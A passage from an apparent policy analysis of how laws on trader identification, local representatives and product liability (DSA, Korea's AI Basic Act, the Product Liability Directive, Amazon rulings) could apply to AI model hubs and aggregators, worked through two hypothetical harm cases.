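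The American equivalent, the INFORM Consumers Act, has applied since June 2023. It covers only physical goods, so it does not apply to AI models, but it shows how a legislator can set thresholds. According to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance, a marketplace must collect a seller's bank, tax and contact details once the seller has made at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue on the site within a year. The marketplace has ten days to collect the details and another ten to verify them. Once a seller's revenue reaches $20,000 a year, the marketplace must also show buyers the seller's name, address and contact details. People who sell only from home can keep their street address private if buyers can reach them another way.

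App stores do fall under Article 30. Apple asks developers who distribute apps in the EU whether they are traders, and in February 2025 it began removing the apps of those who had not answered. Apple shows a trader's address, telephone number and e-mail address on the app's page. Developers who say they are not traders can keep their apps in the store, with a notice that EU consumer law does not apply to contracts with them.

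Google is going further than the law requires. Its *Android developer verification* describes a programme that requires makers of Android apps to register and prove their identity, even if they distribute only outside Google's store. Google (2025) expected the rule to cover every app installed on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026, but the version that took effect there on 30 September covers apps from participating stores. Simons (2026) reports in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that Google will extend it worldwide from January 2027, first to seven app distributors and then, over several months, to every source of apps.

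People will still be able to install an unverified app, but the first time they must find a hidden setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. Google can impose this because it controls the software on the phone. A hub has no such control over a personal computer, which will run any model file its owner finds, so a know-your-developer rule for hubs would be much easier to avoid.

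### Russmedia and checks before publication

In December 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, required a platform to check an advertiser's identity for a different reason, to protect a person who appears in the advertisement (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025). In August 2018 an unidentified person had placed an advertisement on a Romanian classified-ads site owned by Russmedia. The advertisement offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The first court awarded her €7,000, a second decided that Russmedia was merely a host, and a third asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

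The Court held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the woman's personal data, sharing responsibility for it under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Before publishing, the operator of such a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as claims about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has given explicit consent or another exception applies. It must also take measures against the copying of these advertisements. It cannot avoid these duties by relying on the protection for hosts.

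The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had proposed that a marketplace should verify the identity of its advertisers but need not check the content of advertisements systematically (Euronews, 2025). Under the Court's approach, most advertisers do not have to prove their identity, but the platform has to examine every advertisement to find the sensitive ones.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Conventus Law notes that it may be limited to its unusual facts, but sees little in the reasoning that would exclude ordinary posts on other platforms. The facts predate the DSA, but Mondaq's *Toward a two-tier liability regime for online platforms* says the reasoning would very likely apply today. The DSA leaves data protection law unaffected.

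A hub's closest parallel to the advert in Russmedia is the model's page. If an uploader advertised an undressing LoRA there with fake nudes of a recognisable woman, the hub would be publishing sexual material about her at a stranger's request, as Russmedia did, and a court might well expect it to have asked for her consent. The ruling is much harder to apply to a LoRA that can undress anybody, because the file isn't about any particular person.

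### Local agents

Identity checks do not help with a developer who is known but abroad, so several laws require foreign companies to appoint a local agent. Article 54 of the AI Act requires this of some developers.

Under Article 13 of the DSA, a platform based outside the EU must publish the contact details of its legal representative there and give the representative enough power and money to comply with the authorities' decisions. The authorities can also hold the representative liable for breaches, which Article 54 of the AI Act does not provide for. But the representative acts for the hub, so Article 13 does not give a European victim anyone to contact at the developer of a model listed there.

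South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to companies that develop AI or build services on it. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the conditions under which one without a Korean office must appoint a domestic agent:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million);
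- at least a million Korean users a day, on average, over three months;
- an earlier fine for ignoring an order from the science ministry.

According to the lawyer Lee Soo-kyung's *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026), a company's domestic agent in South Korea submits safety reports, asks the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and helps the company keep its safety documents accurate. If the agent breaks the law in these tasks, the company is responsible. A company that fails to appoint an agent faces a flat fine of 20 million won (about $13,000), a negligible amount for a company with a trillion won in revenue.

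The ministry is also deferring most fines for at least a year. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐*, reported in August that only Anthropic had registered an agent. A separate Korean consumer law may do more for individuals. Lee Min-hyung (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that large overseas platforms, including OpenAI, must appoint a representative by 21 January 2027 to handle consumer disputes as well as officials' questions.

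Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Korean thresholds. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* objects that they apply only to the largest foreign companies. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank, calls for dropping revenue and user numbers and basing oversight on whether a system is high-impact, regardless of who made it. For open weights, ITIF has the better argument. A developer that gives a model away earns no revenue from it and cannot count the people who run it at home, so the thresholds would mainly catch developers with large revenue from other sources.

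Senators Durbin and Hawley proposed a much broader duty in U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025). Before making an AI system available in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint a permanent resident as its agent to receive legal papers. The Attorney General would keep a public register of agents. The bill sets no minimum size for developers, so the duty could cover a student in Nairobi who uploads one fine-tune to an American hub. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a developer without an agent from deploying its system. But the court would have trouble enforcing that order abroad, and this part of the bill does not require hubs to check the register.

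The AI LEAD Act is still a bill. In June 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the last action. A longer draft bill on Senator Blackburn's website includes the same plan for a register.

| Rule | Who must give details or appoint an agent | Status in December 2026 | Effect on uploaders to a free hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 30 | Traders who sell to consumers on a platform | In force | None |
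| INFORM Consumers Act | High-volume sellers of physical goods | In force | None |
| Apple's trader rule | Makers of apps in Apple's EU stores | In force | None |
| Android verification | Makers of Android apps | In force in four countries; wider from January 2027 | None |
| Russmedia ruling | Advertisers whose advertisements contain sensitive data | Binding on courts in the EU | Possible, if a model's page shows real people |
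| DSA, Article 13 | Platforms with no EU establishment | In force | None; the duty is the hub's |
| AI Basic Act | Large foreign AI companies | In force; most fines deferred | Only on the largest |
| AI LEAD Act | Foreign developers of any size | Bill in committee | Would cover foreign developers |

### What a rule for model hubs would contain

None of these rules requires a hub to identify the people who upload models to it. A legislator who wanted such a requirement could take most of its provisions from these rules, but would have to settle several questions that do not arise with goods such as shoes or phone cases.

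The hub should verify the person or company behind the account, since that is the party it deals with. A registration number and a confirmed address would usually be enough for a company, while an individual would need to provide an identity document or electronic identification. But the uploader may not be the developer. A repackager such as lmstudio-community can prove its own identity without knowing how the models it offers were trained, so uploaders should also have to state which model theirs derives from. A foreign company above a certain size would also have to provide the name of its local representative and that representative's written acceptance.

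A hub does not need to publish everything it verifies. Article 30 requires platforms to publish a trader's address because buyers may want their money back, but a volunteer who gives a model away has no buyers. A hub could publish a company's full details. For an individual, it could show only a verified mark, a country and a way to send a message, and reveal the name when a court or competent authority orders it. Copies of a model stay in use for years after the uploader closes the account, so the hub would also have to keep the records longer than the six months in Article 30, which would make a leak more damaging.

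Choosing where the requirement should start is harder. A threshold of 200 downloads would have exempted about 55% of the models in the Hugging Face download records described earlier, and still covered nearly all downloads. But downloads are a poor guide to harm, because one copy of an undressing tool can be used to humiliate students throughout a school. An uploader could also spread one tool over ten accounts to stay below the threshold, and a hostile company or government could repeatedly download a critic's model to push it over the threshold and force the critic to identify himself.

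A second trigger, based on what the uploader wants to do, would cover some of these cases. The hub could require verification before an uploader opens a public demo that edits photographs of people, however few visitors it has. Demos run on the hub's computers, so the hub has a good reason to know whose code it is running. It could also require verification for models that uploaders label as sexual, though uploaders could leave off the label. Rules that go beyond what uploaders do or declare would require the hub to judge what a model can do.

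Article 30 gave platforms 12 months to collect the details of traders already on their sites, then required them to suspend those who had not complied. On a hub, the same rule would remove many harmless models whose makers have died, changed jobs or forgotten their passwords, and would break software that depends on them. It would be better to leave old models available with a warning that nobody has verified the uploader, and to switch off their demos. A university or foundation could also take over a useful model and list it under its own name.

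The rule does not cover copies outside the hub, but anyone who repackages one and uploads it to the same hub would at least have to give a name.

### Signed files and proven identities

Developers can sign model files cryptographically, but a signature does not prove a developer's identity. The developer's software creates two linked numbers, a private key that the developer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a model, the software reduces the file to a short fingerprint, which changes if even one weight changes, and uses the private key to compute a signature from that fingerprint. A user's software calculates the fingerprint of the downloaded copy and uses the public key to check it against the signature.

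If the signature check succeeds, the file is exactly the one that the holder of the private key signed, but the check does not identify that person. Anyone can create a pair of keys in a second under any name, or under none, and anyone who steals a private key can produce valid signatures with it. A valid signature on the LoRA in Case A would show only that nobody had altered the undressing tool since it was signed.

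Signatures still help investigators, because a signing key shared by two accounts is good evidence that the same person is behind both. They also help users tell a company's models from imitations if the company publishes its public key on its website. But when someone repackages a model by storing its weights at lower precision, the file's fingerprint changes, so the original signature no longer matches, and the repackager can sign the new file only with another key.

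Google's programme for Android developers combines signing with proof of identity. According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, developers must supply government identification and evidence of their private signing key. Someone who finds a harmful app can then trace its signature to a key, and Google can trace the key to a person. A hub could do the same for models, and would need government identification only to link a key to a person.

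### Unnamed models on aggregators

On 11 March 2026 a model called Hunter Alpha appeared on the aggregator OpenRouter, free and with no developer named. The platform described it as a "stealth model", according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. Many people guessed that the Chinese company DeepSeek was testing its next system. About a week later Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, confirmed that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its model MiMo-V2-Pro. By then users had run more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) through it, according to TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*.

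Xiaomi's listing on OpenRouter is a hard case for a know-your-developer rule because the platform may have known who made the model when its users did not. OpenRouter had to send customers' requests somewhere, so it presumably dealt with Xiaomi or a company acting for it. If the rule only required aggregators to verify developers privately, the listing could have fully complied.

There are good reasons to allow such tests. People judge a model differently when they know who made it, so a company that wants honest opinions before a launch will not get them under its own brand. Xiaomi was also a large, traceable company that did identify itself, so anyone harmed by the model would have had a company to sue after a week.

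But users had to make choices during that week. OpenRouter warned on its *Hunter Alpha* page that the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model. Anyone who pasted in a client's contract was giving it to a company whose name and country they did not know. The GDPR normally entitles people to know who is collecting their personal data, and a private check by the platform does not tell them.

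A sensible rule could let an aggregator withhold the developer's name for a few weeks if it tells users which country receives their data and what data the developer keeps. The aggregator would also have to forward complaints and reveal the name if someone is injured. Businesses that build products for patients or children should not use an unnamed model, since they cannot ask anyone for its test results.

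### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that people have a right to publish anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous election leaflets, partly because anonymity protects unpopular speakers from retaliation. Courts have not settled how far model weights count as speech, but models can be political, as was the voice model that produced recordings of Xi Jinping singing. Under a strict rule, Hugging Face would have had the identity document of that model's maker on file when it received the request to remove the model.

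Supporters reply that the hub can withhold the name from the public and disclose it only on a court order. This protects a French developer better than one whose government controls the courts or whose relatives are within reach of its police. The rule could also let a separate identity company or a university check the developer's identity document and give the hub only a code. The hub could then recognise a banned person who came back, and a court in the identity company's country could order the company to connect the code to a name. That would protect researchers at risk reasonably well if they trust the company and the courts in its country.

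The people the rule is meant to catch are the most likely to cheat. A maker of undressing tools can buy a forged document, pay somebody to lend a real one or set up a shell company, and "best efforts" will not expose a good forgery. He can also upload to a hub that doesn't check. Supporters can reply that cheating takes money and effort and has to be repeated after each ban. That is probably enough to stop a bored teenager, but much less likely to stop a business that makes its money from fake nudes. A false name may also be worse than none, because the police could waste weeks investigating the person whose passport was used.

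Hobbyists make up much of the hubs' membership and mostly do nothing wrong. Keep Android Open objects that developers would have to pay Google a fee and show identification before sharing an app with friends. In response to such criticism, Google created accounts for students and hobbyists that require no fee or government document but limit each app to 20 devices. A hub could likewise let unverified members share models with a small group of named people, or publish them up to a download limit that most uploaders would never reach.

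Keep Android Open also warns against letting one company decide whose software people may trust. The concern applies at least as strongly to models. If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, an AI chip maker would hold the identity documents of developers who work for its competitors, and could delay or refuse their verification. An independent identity service, or a right of appeal like the one Article 30 gives traders, would remove much of this danger.

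### The two cases

In Case A the result depends on when the check happens. Under a rule that starts at 200 downloads, the woman's classmates could have been among the first 200 to download the model. Under a rule that requires verification before anyone publishes an image-editing demo, the uploader would have had to show a document before the tool ran on the hub's machines. He might have given up, used a false document, or released only the downloadable LoRA, which someone with a suitable computer could still use.

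If the uploader did give his real name, the woman would gain more than she does from the rules on hosts. She could ask a court to make the hub disclose it, then sue him or give the name to the police. Knowing this is what would deter him. She would still need to work out which tool her classmates used, and he might be a student with no savings. Russmedia would help her only if the hub had published something about her, but the picture was in her classmates' chat.

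In Case B, the useful part of the rule is the local representative. The identity check adds nothing, because everyone knows who the developer is. If hubs could list the model only after the developer had appointed a representative, the health regulator could send its request for the safety tests to that representative. The man in hospital could deliver his claim there too, instead of sending papers abroad through official channels, which often takes months.

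Whether he would then get an answer or any money depends on the representative's duties. A representative who only receives letters can forward the request and report that the developer has not replied. One who is liable for the developer's breaches, as under Article 13 of the DSA, has a strong reason to obtain the tests before accepting the job. Such a representative would charge more and turn down risky clients, so some developers would find nobody to represent them. Liability to regulators would still not cover the man's hospital bill unless the law also made the representative liable for damages or required them to carry insurance.

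The developer could also refuse to appoint anyone and let the hubs drop its model. The regulator would then lose its main means of pressure, and many people would lose a model that served them well. The health app, however, would keep working as long as the hosting company kept its copy of the weights. To stop the app from using the model, the rule would have to bind aggregators and hosting companies as well as hubs. These companies are easier to regulate than hubs because they have paying customers and have to keep the model running, but each would have to check whether the developer of every model it offers has a representative in every country where it does business.

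## The view that the platform should answer in the developer's place

On this view, a platform that offers a model should owe whatever the developer would have owed, unless it can identify a developer whom the victim can sue and the regulator can question. Checking a developer's identity or having a representative accept court papers does not ensure that the victim is compensated.

The main argument is that when the developer cannot be reached, the aggregator that sold access to the model should bear the loss, because it profited from the risk. The man in hospital cannot pass his bill on to anyone. The aggregator chose to list the model, earned money from each request and has an address and a bank account. It could have refused the model, demanded a deposit from the developer or bought insurance, and it can recover the cost from its customers a fraction of a cent at a time.

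Supporters also see unfair competition. A developer with a European office expects to pay compensation for its mistakes and sets its prices accordingly, while a developer whom nobody can sue can charge less. A platform that had to answer for untraceable developers would charge them more or turn them away. It would also have its own reason to find out who its developers were, so legislators would not have to decide which documents it should check or how many downloads should trigger a check.

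Many people already expect shops to answer in the maker's place. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The law on phone chargers is the best guide to how platform liability might work, because cheap goods from distant sellers created the same problem years before AI models did.

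### Goods sold from abroad

EU product law used to rely on importers. A company that brought foreign kettles into Europe became responsible for their safety, and an inspector could visit its office. Online shopping often removed the importer. A customer can now order from a seller on another continent and receive the kettle from a European warehouse whose operator never owned it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) gave such operators a legal role. A fulfilment service provider is a business that offers at least two of four services (warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching) without owning the products. Postal, parcel and freight companies do not count. Under Article 4, nobody may put a product covered by the rule on the EU market unless one of these parties is in the EU to take responsibility for it:

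1. the manufacturer;
2. the importer, if the manufacturer is elsewhere;
3. an authorised representative with a written mandate from the manufacturer;
4. the fulfilment service provider, for the products it handles, if none of the others is in the EU.

The responsible party must check that the manufacturer has drawn up the required safety documents, supply them to the authorities on request, report risks and make sure someone corrects any fault. Its name and postal address must appear on the product, the parcel or an accompanying document. The rule has applied since July 2021 to certain goods, such as toys, electrical goods and protective equipment, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the new responsible economic operator requirement* (2021). A warehouse company that doesn't want these tasks has good reason to ask for the importer's name before accepting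 goods.

The General Product Safety Regulation extended the requirement to most other consumer products in December 2024. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) explains that online listings must name the "responsible person" in the EU and give contact details. Marketplaces must have a contact point for the authorities and remove a dangerous product within two working days of an order.

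Article 4 still does not list marketplaces that only connect buyers and sellers. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, wants to add them. *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* contains a coalition's request that the Commission use the planned act to make the platform responsible whenever no other liable business exists in the EU or nobody can trace one. The version published by ECOS, an environmental group, would require the platform to prove that such a business exists. The letter is the fullest current statement of the view for goods, and replacing "products" with "models" would turn it into a proposal for hubs.

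EU legislators have already partly adopted this view in customs law. In September 2026 they approved a reform that treats non-EU platforms as importers when they sell to customers in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets non-EU platforms with strict customs reforms and penalties overhaul* (2026). The platforms must pay the duties, ensure the goods comply with EU law, and have an establishment or a certified representative in the EU (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight*, 2026). World Footwear reports the coalition's reply that customs officers see a product only once, and that afterwards the authorities often have no business in the EU against which they can enforce the law.

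### The Product Liability Directive

Regulation 2019/1020 gives authorities someone to contact but does not entitle an injured person to money. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers compensation and replaces a law from 1985. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

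The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text applied to products "after 9 December" and the old law only to those before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. Each country must also pass its own law, because an injured person cannot normally rely on a directive against a private company. The German parliament passed one in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), but Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

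The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles an old argument by treating software as a product. According to its preamble, this holds whether the software runs on the customer's device or on a distant server, and AI systems are among the examples. The legislators did not mention model weights, but a component can be intangible, so a model inside an app probably counts as a component of the app.

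| Party | When it must pay |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including anyone who puts their own name on the product | Whenever a defect caused the damage |
| Maker of a defective component | If the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its use, and it made the product defective |
| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
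| Distributor, such as a shop | If nobody can identify any of these parties in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
| Online platform on which consumers buy from traders | As for a distributor, but only if the average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product |

The one-month rule means that a shop with good records rarely pays. If a woman whose kettle exploded writes to the shop on 1 March, the shop has until 1 April to name the importer or the wholesaler that supplied it. A shop that bought unlabelled kettles from a seller it cannot trace must pay her itself. The rule therefore works much like a duty to keep track of suppliers, with the victim's damages as the penalty.

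But a shop that names the manufacturer owes nothing, even if the manufacturer is a bankrupt firm in Milan. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money, but they don't have to. The directive therefore protects victims of anonymous or foreign sellers better than victims of insolvent European ones.

The Product Liability Directive could also make local representatives much more useful. Unlike the AI Act, it makes a foreign manufacturer's representative liable for damages, and it defines the role broadly as anyone in the EU with a written mandate from the manufacturer for specified tasks. If a model counts as a product or component, the representative a developer appoints under the AI Act may have to pay for injuries the model causes. No court has decided this, so a firm that offers to represent foreign developers would be wise to buy insurance.

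People who modify products can become manufacturers too. The test in the AI Act guidelines depends on the amount of computation used, and a few hours of training almost never meets it. Where product safety rules set no threshold, the directive's test is whether the change alters the product's original purpose in a way its maker had not foreseen and creates a new hazard. A small LoRA that turns an ordinary image model into a tool for undressing people in photos could do both.

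The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. According to the preamble, offering such software on an open repository does not put it on the market unless the supplier acts commercially. Charging a price is commercial, and so is collecting personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds a volunteer's free program into its product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the program's defects.

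A platform that answers in the developer's place takes over the developer's liability. Under the directive's exclusion, a hobbyist who gives a model away has no liability, so the platform would have none to take over. To make a hub pay for harm caused by that model, legislators would have to hold the hub to a stricter standard than the person who made it.

### Amazon in the American courts

In the United States, state law mostly decides who must pay for a defective product. Many states hold every commercial seller in the chain liable without proof of carelessness, though some have passed "innocent seller" laws that protect retailers to varying degrees, according to Law360's *Retailers Must Navigate State Innocent-Seller Law Patchwork*. Courts have therefore had to decide whether Amazon counts as a seller of the goods that other businesses offer on its site.

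Heather Oberdorf, the plaintiff in *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), was blinded in one eye when a dog collar she had bought from an Amazon seller called The Furry Gang broke and the leash sprang back. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. A federal appeals court held that Amazon counted as a seller under Pennsylvania law, which asks whether the defendant is the only party the victim can reach, whether liability would encourage safety, whether the defendant is better placed than the buyer to keep dangerous goods out of circulation, and whether it can spread the cost. Those four questions nearly summarize the case for platform liability. The full appeals court later set the ruling aside to rehear the case and asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court what state law required, but the parties settled before it answered.

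California's courts have gone further in holding platforms responsible for other companies' products. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and burned Angela Bolger. The seller, a Hong Kong company, did not appear in court. Amazon had stored the battery, charged her for it and sent it in an Amazon package, and a state appeals court held that Amazon could be liable as a shop would be. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California appeals court allowed a claim over a hoverboard that caught fire, even though the seller had shipped it without using Amazon's warehouses. The court found it enough that Amazon had stood between buyer and seller, taking the order and the payment and keeping a fee.

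Other courts disagreed. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that Amazon had stored and delivered for a foreign seller. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the remote control. On that approach, an aggregator would be liable only if it had acquired some right in the model that it could pass on.

In July 2021 the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began proceedings against Amazon over carbon monoxide detectors, hair dryers and children's sleepwear that outside sellers sold through Fulfilled by Amazon. In this programme, Amazon stores a seller's goods, takes the customer's payment, ships the order and answers the customer's questions (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). In July 2024 the CPSC decided unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 of these products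 and was legally responsible for their recall.

According to Modern Distribution Management's *Amazon Sues CPSC Over Product Recall Liability*, Amazon relied on an exception in the federal statute for a business that "solely receives, holds or otherwise transports" a product without taking ownership. The dispute was largely about the word "solely". The commission, quoted by Consumer Reports, replied that Amazon "exerts extensive control" over the products, from pricing and payment to returns and refunds.

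The final order, issued in January 2025, requires Amazon to send recall notices, give full refunds to customers who prove that they have destroyed or disposed of a product, and submit monthly progress reports for five years (CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*). Amazon sued that March, and the two sides were still in settlement talks in early 2026 (Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April*, 2026). On 24 November 2026 a federal court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC and dismissed Amazon's suit, the agency announced. Amazon told Dow Jones that it was reviewing its options, so it may still appeal (Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders*, 2026).

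The order requires refunds and warnings but not compensation for burns or poisoning. It shows that an American regulator can make a middleman do a manufacturer's job, but an injured person's right to sue still depends largely on the state. The statute covers physical consumer products, so the ruling can only suggest an approach for AI models.

### The economics of making someone else pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to avoid it. Suppose that a €30,000 test would remove a 10% chance that a model causes €1 million of harm. A developer who expects to pay the full €1 million saves €100,000 on average by running the test. A developer with only €50,000 to lose saves €5,000 on average, so he skips it. A developer whom nobody can find expects to pay nothing, however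 rich he is, so liability gives him no reason to run the test.

When a developer cannot be reached, the obvious response is to put pressure on someone else who can pay. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman set out when the law should hold a third party liable for failing to stop someone else's misconduct. Ordinary penalties must have failed to deter the wrongdoer, and the third party must lack enough reason of its own to intervene. The third party must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.

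Unreachable developers meet the condition about penalties almost by definition. A hub's own incentives are probably too weak as well, since it suffers little from harm to strangers beyond bad publicity. The other two conditions are harder to meet. An auditor is a good gatekeeper because a company cannot sell shares to the public without an audit, but someone Hugging Face turns away can upload the same file to another site.

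Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier applied similar reasoning to platforms in *Holding Platforms Liable* (2021), a mathematical model of a platform that connects users with both safe and harmful firms. If the firms can pay for the harm they do, the platform doesn't need to be liable, because harmful firms find it too expensive to join. If they cannot, liability gives the platform a reason to charge firms more, which drives some harmful ones away, and to spend money finding and removing others. Hua and Spier also found that making the platform pay for all the remaining harm may not be best, and that the right share depends partly on how much competition the platform faces and whether the victims are its users or bystanders.

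The two cases differ on this point. The man in Case B was a customer. If health apps on an aggregator become known for bad advice, people will buy fewer of them, and the aggregator will lose some money even without liability. The woman in Case A never used the hub, and nobody who wants an undressing tool will go elsewhere because it harmed her. The economic argument for platform liability is therefore stronger in her case, although existing law helps her less.

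A made-up example shows how liability can either lower or raise the total cost of harm. A platform lists 10,000 models a year from unreachable developers and earns €100 from each. Twenty of the models cause €50,000 of harm each. A check costs €40 per model and catches three-quarters of the harmful ones, but also leads the platform to refuse 1% of the 9,980 lawful models by mistake. Each lawful model is worth €1,000 to its users.

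Without liability, the platform has no reason to spend €400,000 on checks, and the harm costs victims €1 million. With full liability, it checks every model, because paying €400,000 for the checks and €250,000 for the harm they miss is cheaper than paying €1 million in damages. The last column changes only the share of lawful models that the platform refuses by mistake.

| Cost in euros | No platform liability | Full liability, 1% refused by mistake | Full liability, 5% refused by mistake |
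|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Harm to victims | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Lawful models lost | 0 | 99,800 | 499,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 749,800 | 1,149,000 |

Compared with leaving the victims unpaid, liability saves about €250,000 at an error rate of 1% and costs about €149,000 more at 5%. The two cost the same at roughly 3.5%. The platform would still check every model at 5%, because refusing a lawful model costs users €1,000 but costs the platform only its €100 fee. Liability makes the platform pay for the harmful models it lets through, but not for most of the value lost when it refuses lawful ones.

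Partial liability could help here. If the platform owed half of the harm, checks would save it only €375,000, less than they cost, so it would not carry them out. At an error rate of 5%, the total cost would stay at €1 million, lower than under full liability, and the victims would recover half of their losses.

The €100 fee also matters. If the platform earned nothing from the models, it would face a bill of €650,000 even at the lower error rate, and it would do best to drop all 10,000 listings. Users would then lose nearly €10 million of value to prevent €1 million of harm. A hub might subsidise the models from its other business, but its managers would have to justify that every year.

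The example leaves out legal fees, which would make liability look worse, and the chance that makers of harmful models would stop trying, which would make it look better. A legislator using this argument would need to know the platform's real error rate, which may not be near 1%.

### How far a model is like a parcel

The case for platform liability relies heavily on the law of goods, so it matters how closely a model resembles a physical product. The resemblance is fairly close when an aggregator supplies the model and weak when a free hub hosts it.

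A hub stores a model and sends it out on request, much as a warehouse does with goods. Since software is now a product, this comes close to the definition of a fulfilment service provider. A victim's lawyer could argue that storing the file is "warehousing" and sending it is "dispatching", so a commercial hub that offers a foreign company's model would count as one and must compensate the victim if the developer has no importer or representative in the EU.

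The argument is clever but probably wrong for free downloads. Legislators created the role because warehouse companies had taken over much of an importer's work, and the preamble keeps the protection for hosts in place for platforms that play "a mere intermediary role" between traders and consumers. If liability depended on storing the file, a site that gives the model away would be liable, while an aggregator that sells access might not be, since it may store nothing.

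Revenue, by contrast, is a reason to hold aggregators responsible rather than free hubs. An aggregator bills for every request, so it can add a small charge to cover the risk, as a warehouse company can add a few cents per parcel for insurance. A free hub has no payment to which it could add the cost. Recital 103 of the AI Act similarly denies the open-source exemptions to components that are sold or otherwise monetised, including through a software platform.

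A platform can do more about a faulty product if it can contact the buyers. Amazon could carry out the recall order because it knew who had bought each hair dryer and how to refund them. An aggregator also knows its customers and could refund them. A hub usually doesn't know who has its models, because people can download many of them without an account. Asking users to prove they had destroyed a model would also make little sense, since someone who deletes a file may have kept another copy.

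The customs reform also relies on goods crossing a border, where an officer can open a container and the platform's duty payments depend on clearing it. A model file enters the country over an ordinary internet connection, and no official sees it arrive. Authorities would therefore depend on the platform alone to keep out an unrepresented developer's model. They can at least monitor an aggregator's sales.

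The most important difference between a hub and a shop may be the cost of copying. Each kettle costs money to make and ship, so the harm from a faulty design grows roughly in line with sales, as does the seller's income to pay for it. But one free download of a model can lead to a million harmful outputs, none of which earns the hub anything. An insurer would struggle to price that risk. An aggregator bills for each use, so its exposure grows with its income, as a shop's does.

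A court would struggle to say whether a language model offered through a hub or aggregator is safe enough because, unlike a kettle, it has no single purpose to judge it by. The directive takes account of foreseeable use and excuses the maker of a component when the fault lies in the design of the product around it. A platform that stood in for the developer should have the same defence, and that defence would often succeed because the integrator chose the use.

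An aggregator resembles a shop because it earns income, knows its customers and controls each use, although it may not host the models itself. A free hub is closer to a public library that doesn't record its borrowers' names. It becomes more like a shop when it sells early access to models or runs a demo on its own machines, since it can then count the uses and stop them.

### The two cases

The woman in Case A would get nothing from the hub under the Product Liability Directive. The uploader gave the LoRA away and probably did not act commercially, so no product reached the market. Even if one had, an invasion of privacy alone does not entitle her to damages under the directive, though medically recognised psychological harm does. The hub would also argue that the LoRA is not defective because it works as its maker intended. She could reply that the test is the safety the public is entitled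 to expect, and that nobody should expect the law to tolerate a tool the EU has banned.

Her position improves if the uploader sells the tool through the hub, because he is then a trader and the hub may be a platform on which consumers buy from traders. She could demand that the hub identify a liable business in the EU or the uploader who supplied the tool. If the hub could not reliably name either within a month, she could argue that it owed her the damages, provided that the tool's page made the tool look like the hub's own product or that of a trader under its control. Most claims would fail on that condition, because hubs generally show the uploader's account name.

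A new law could go further and make hubs answer for anonymous uploaders in every case. Only this one of the five approaches would let her get compensation from the hub without proof that it had ignored a warning. Hugging Face could afford to pay her, and the directive's rules on contracts would prevent its terms from taking away her right to compensation. She would still have to prove which tool her classmates had used.

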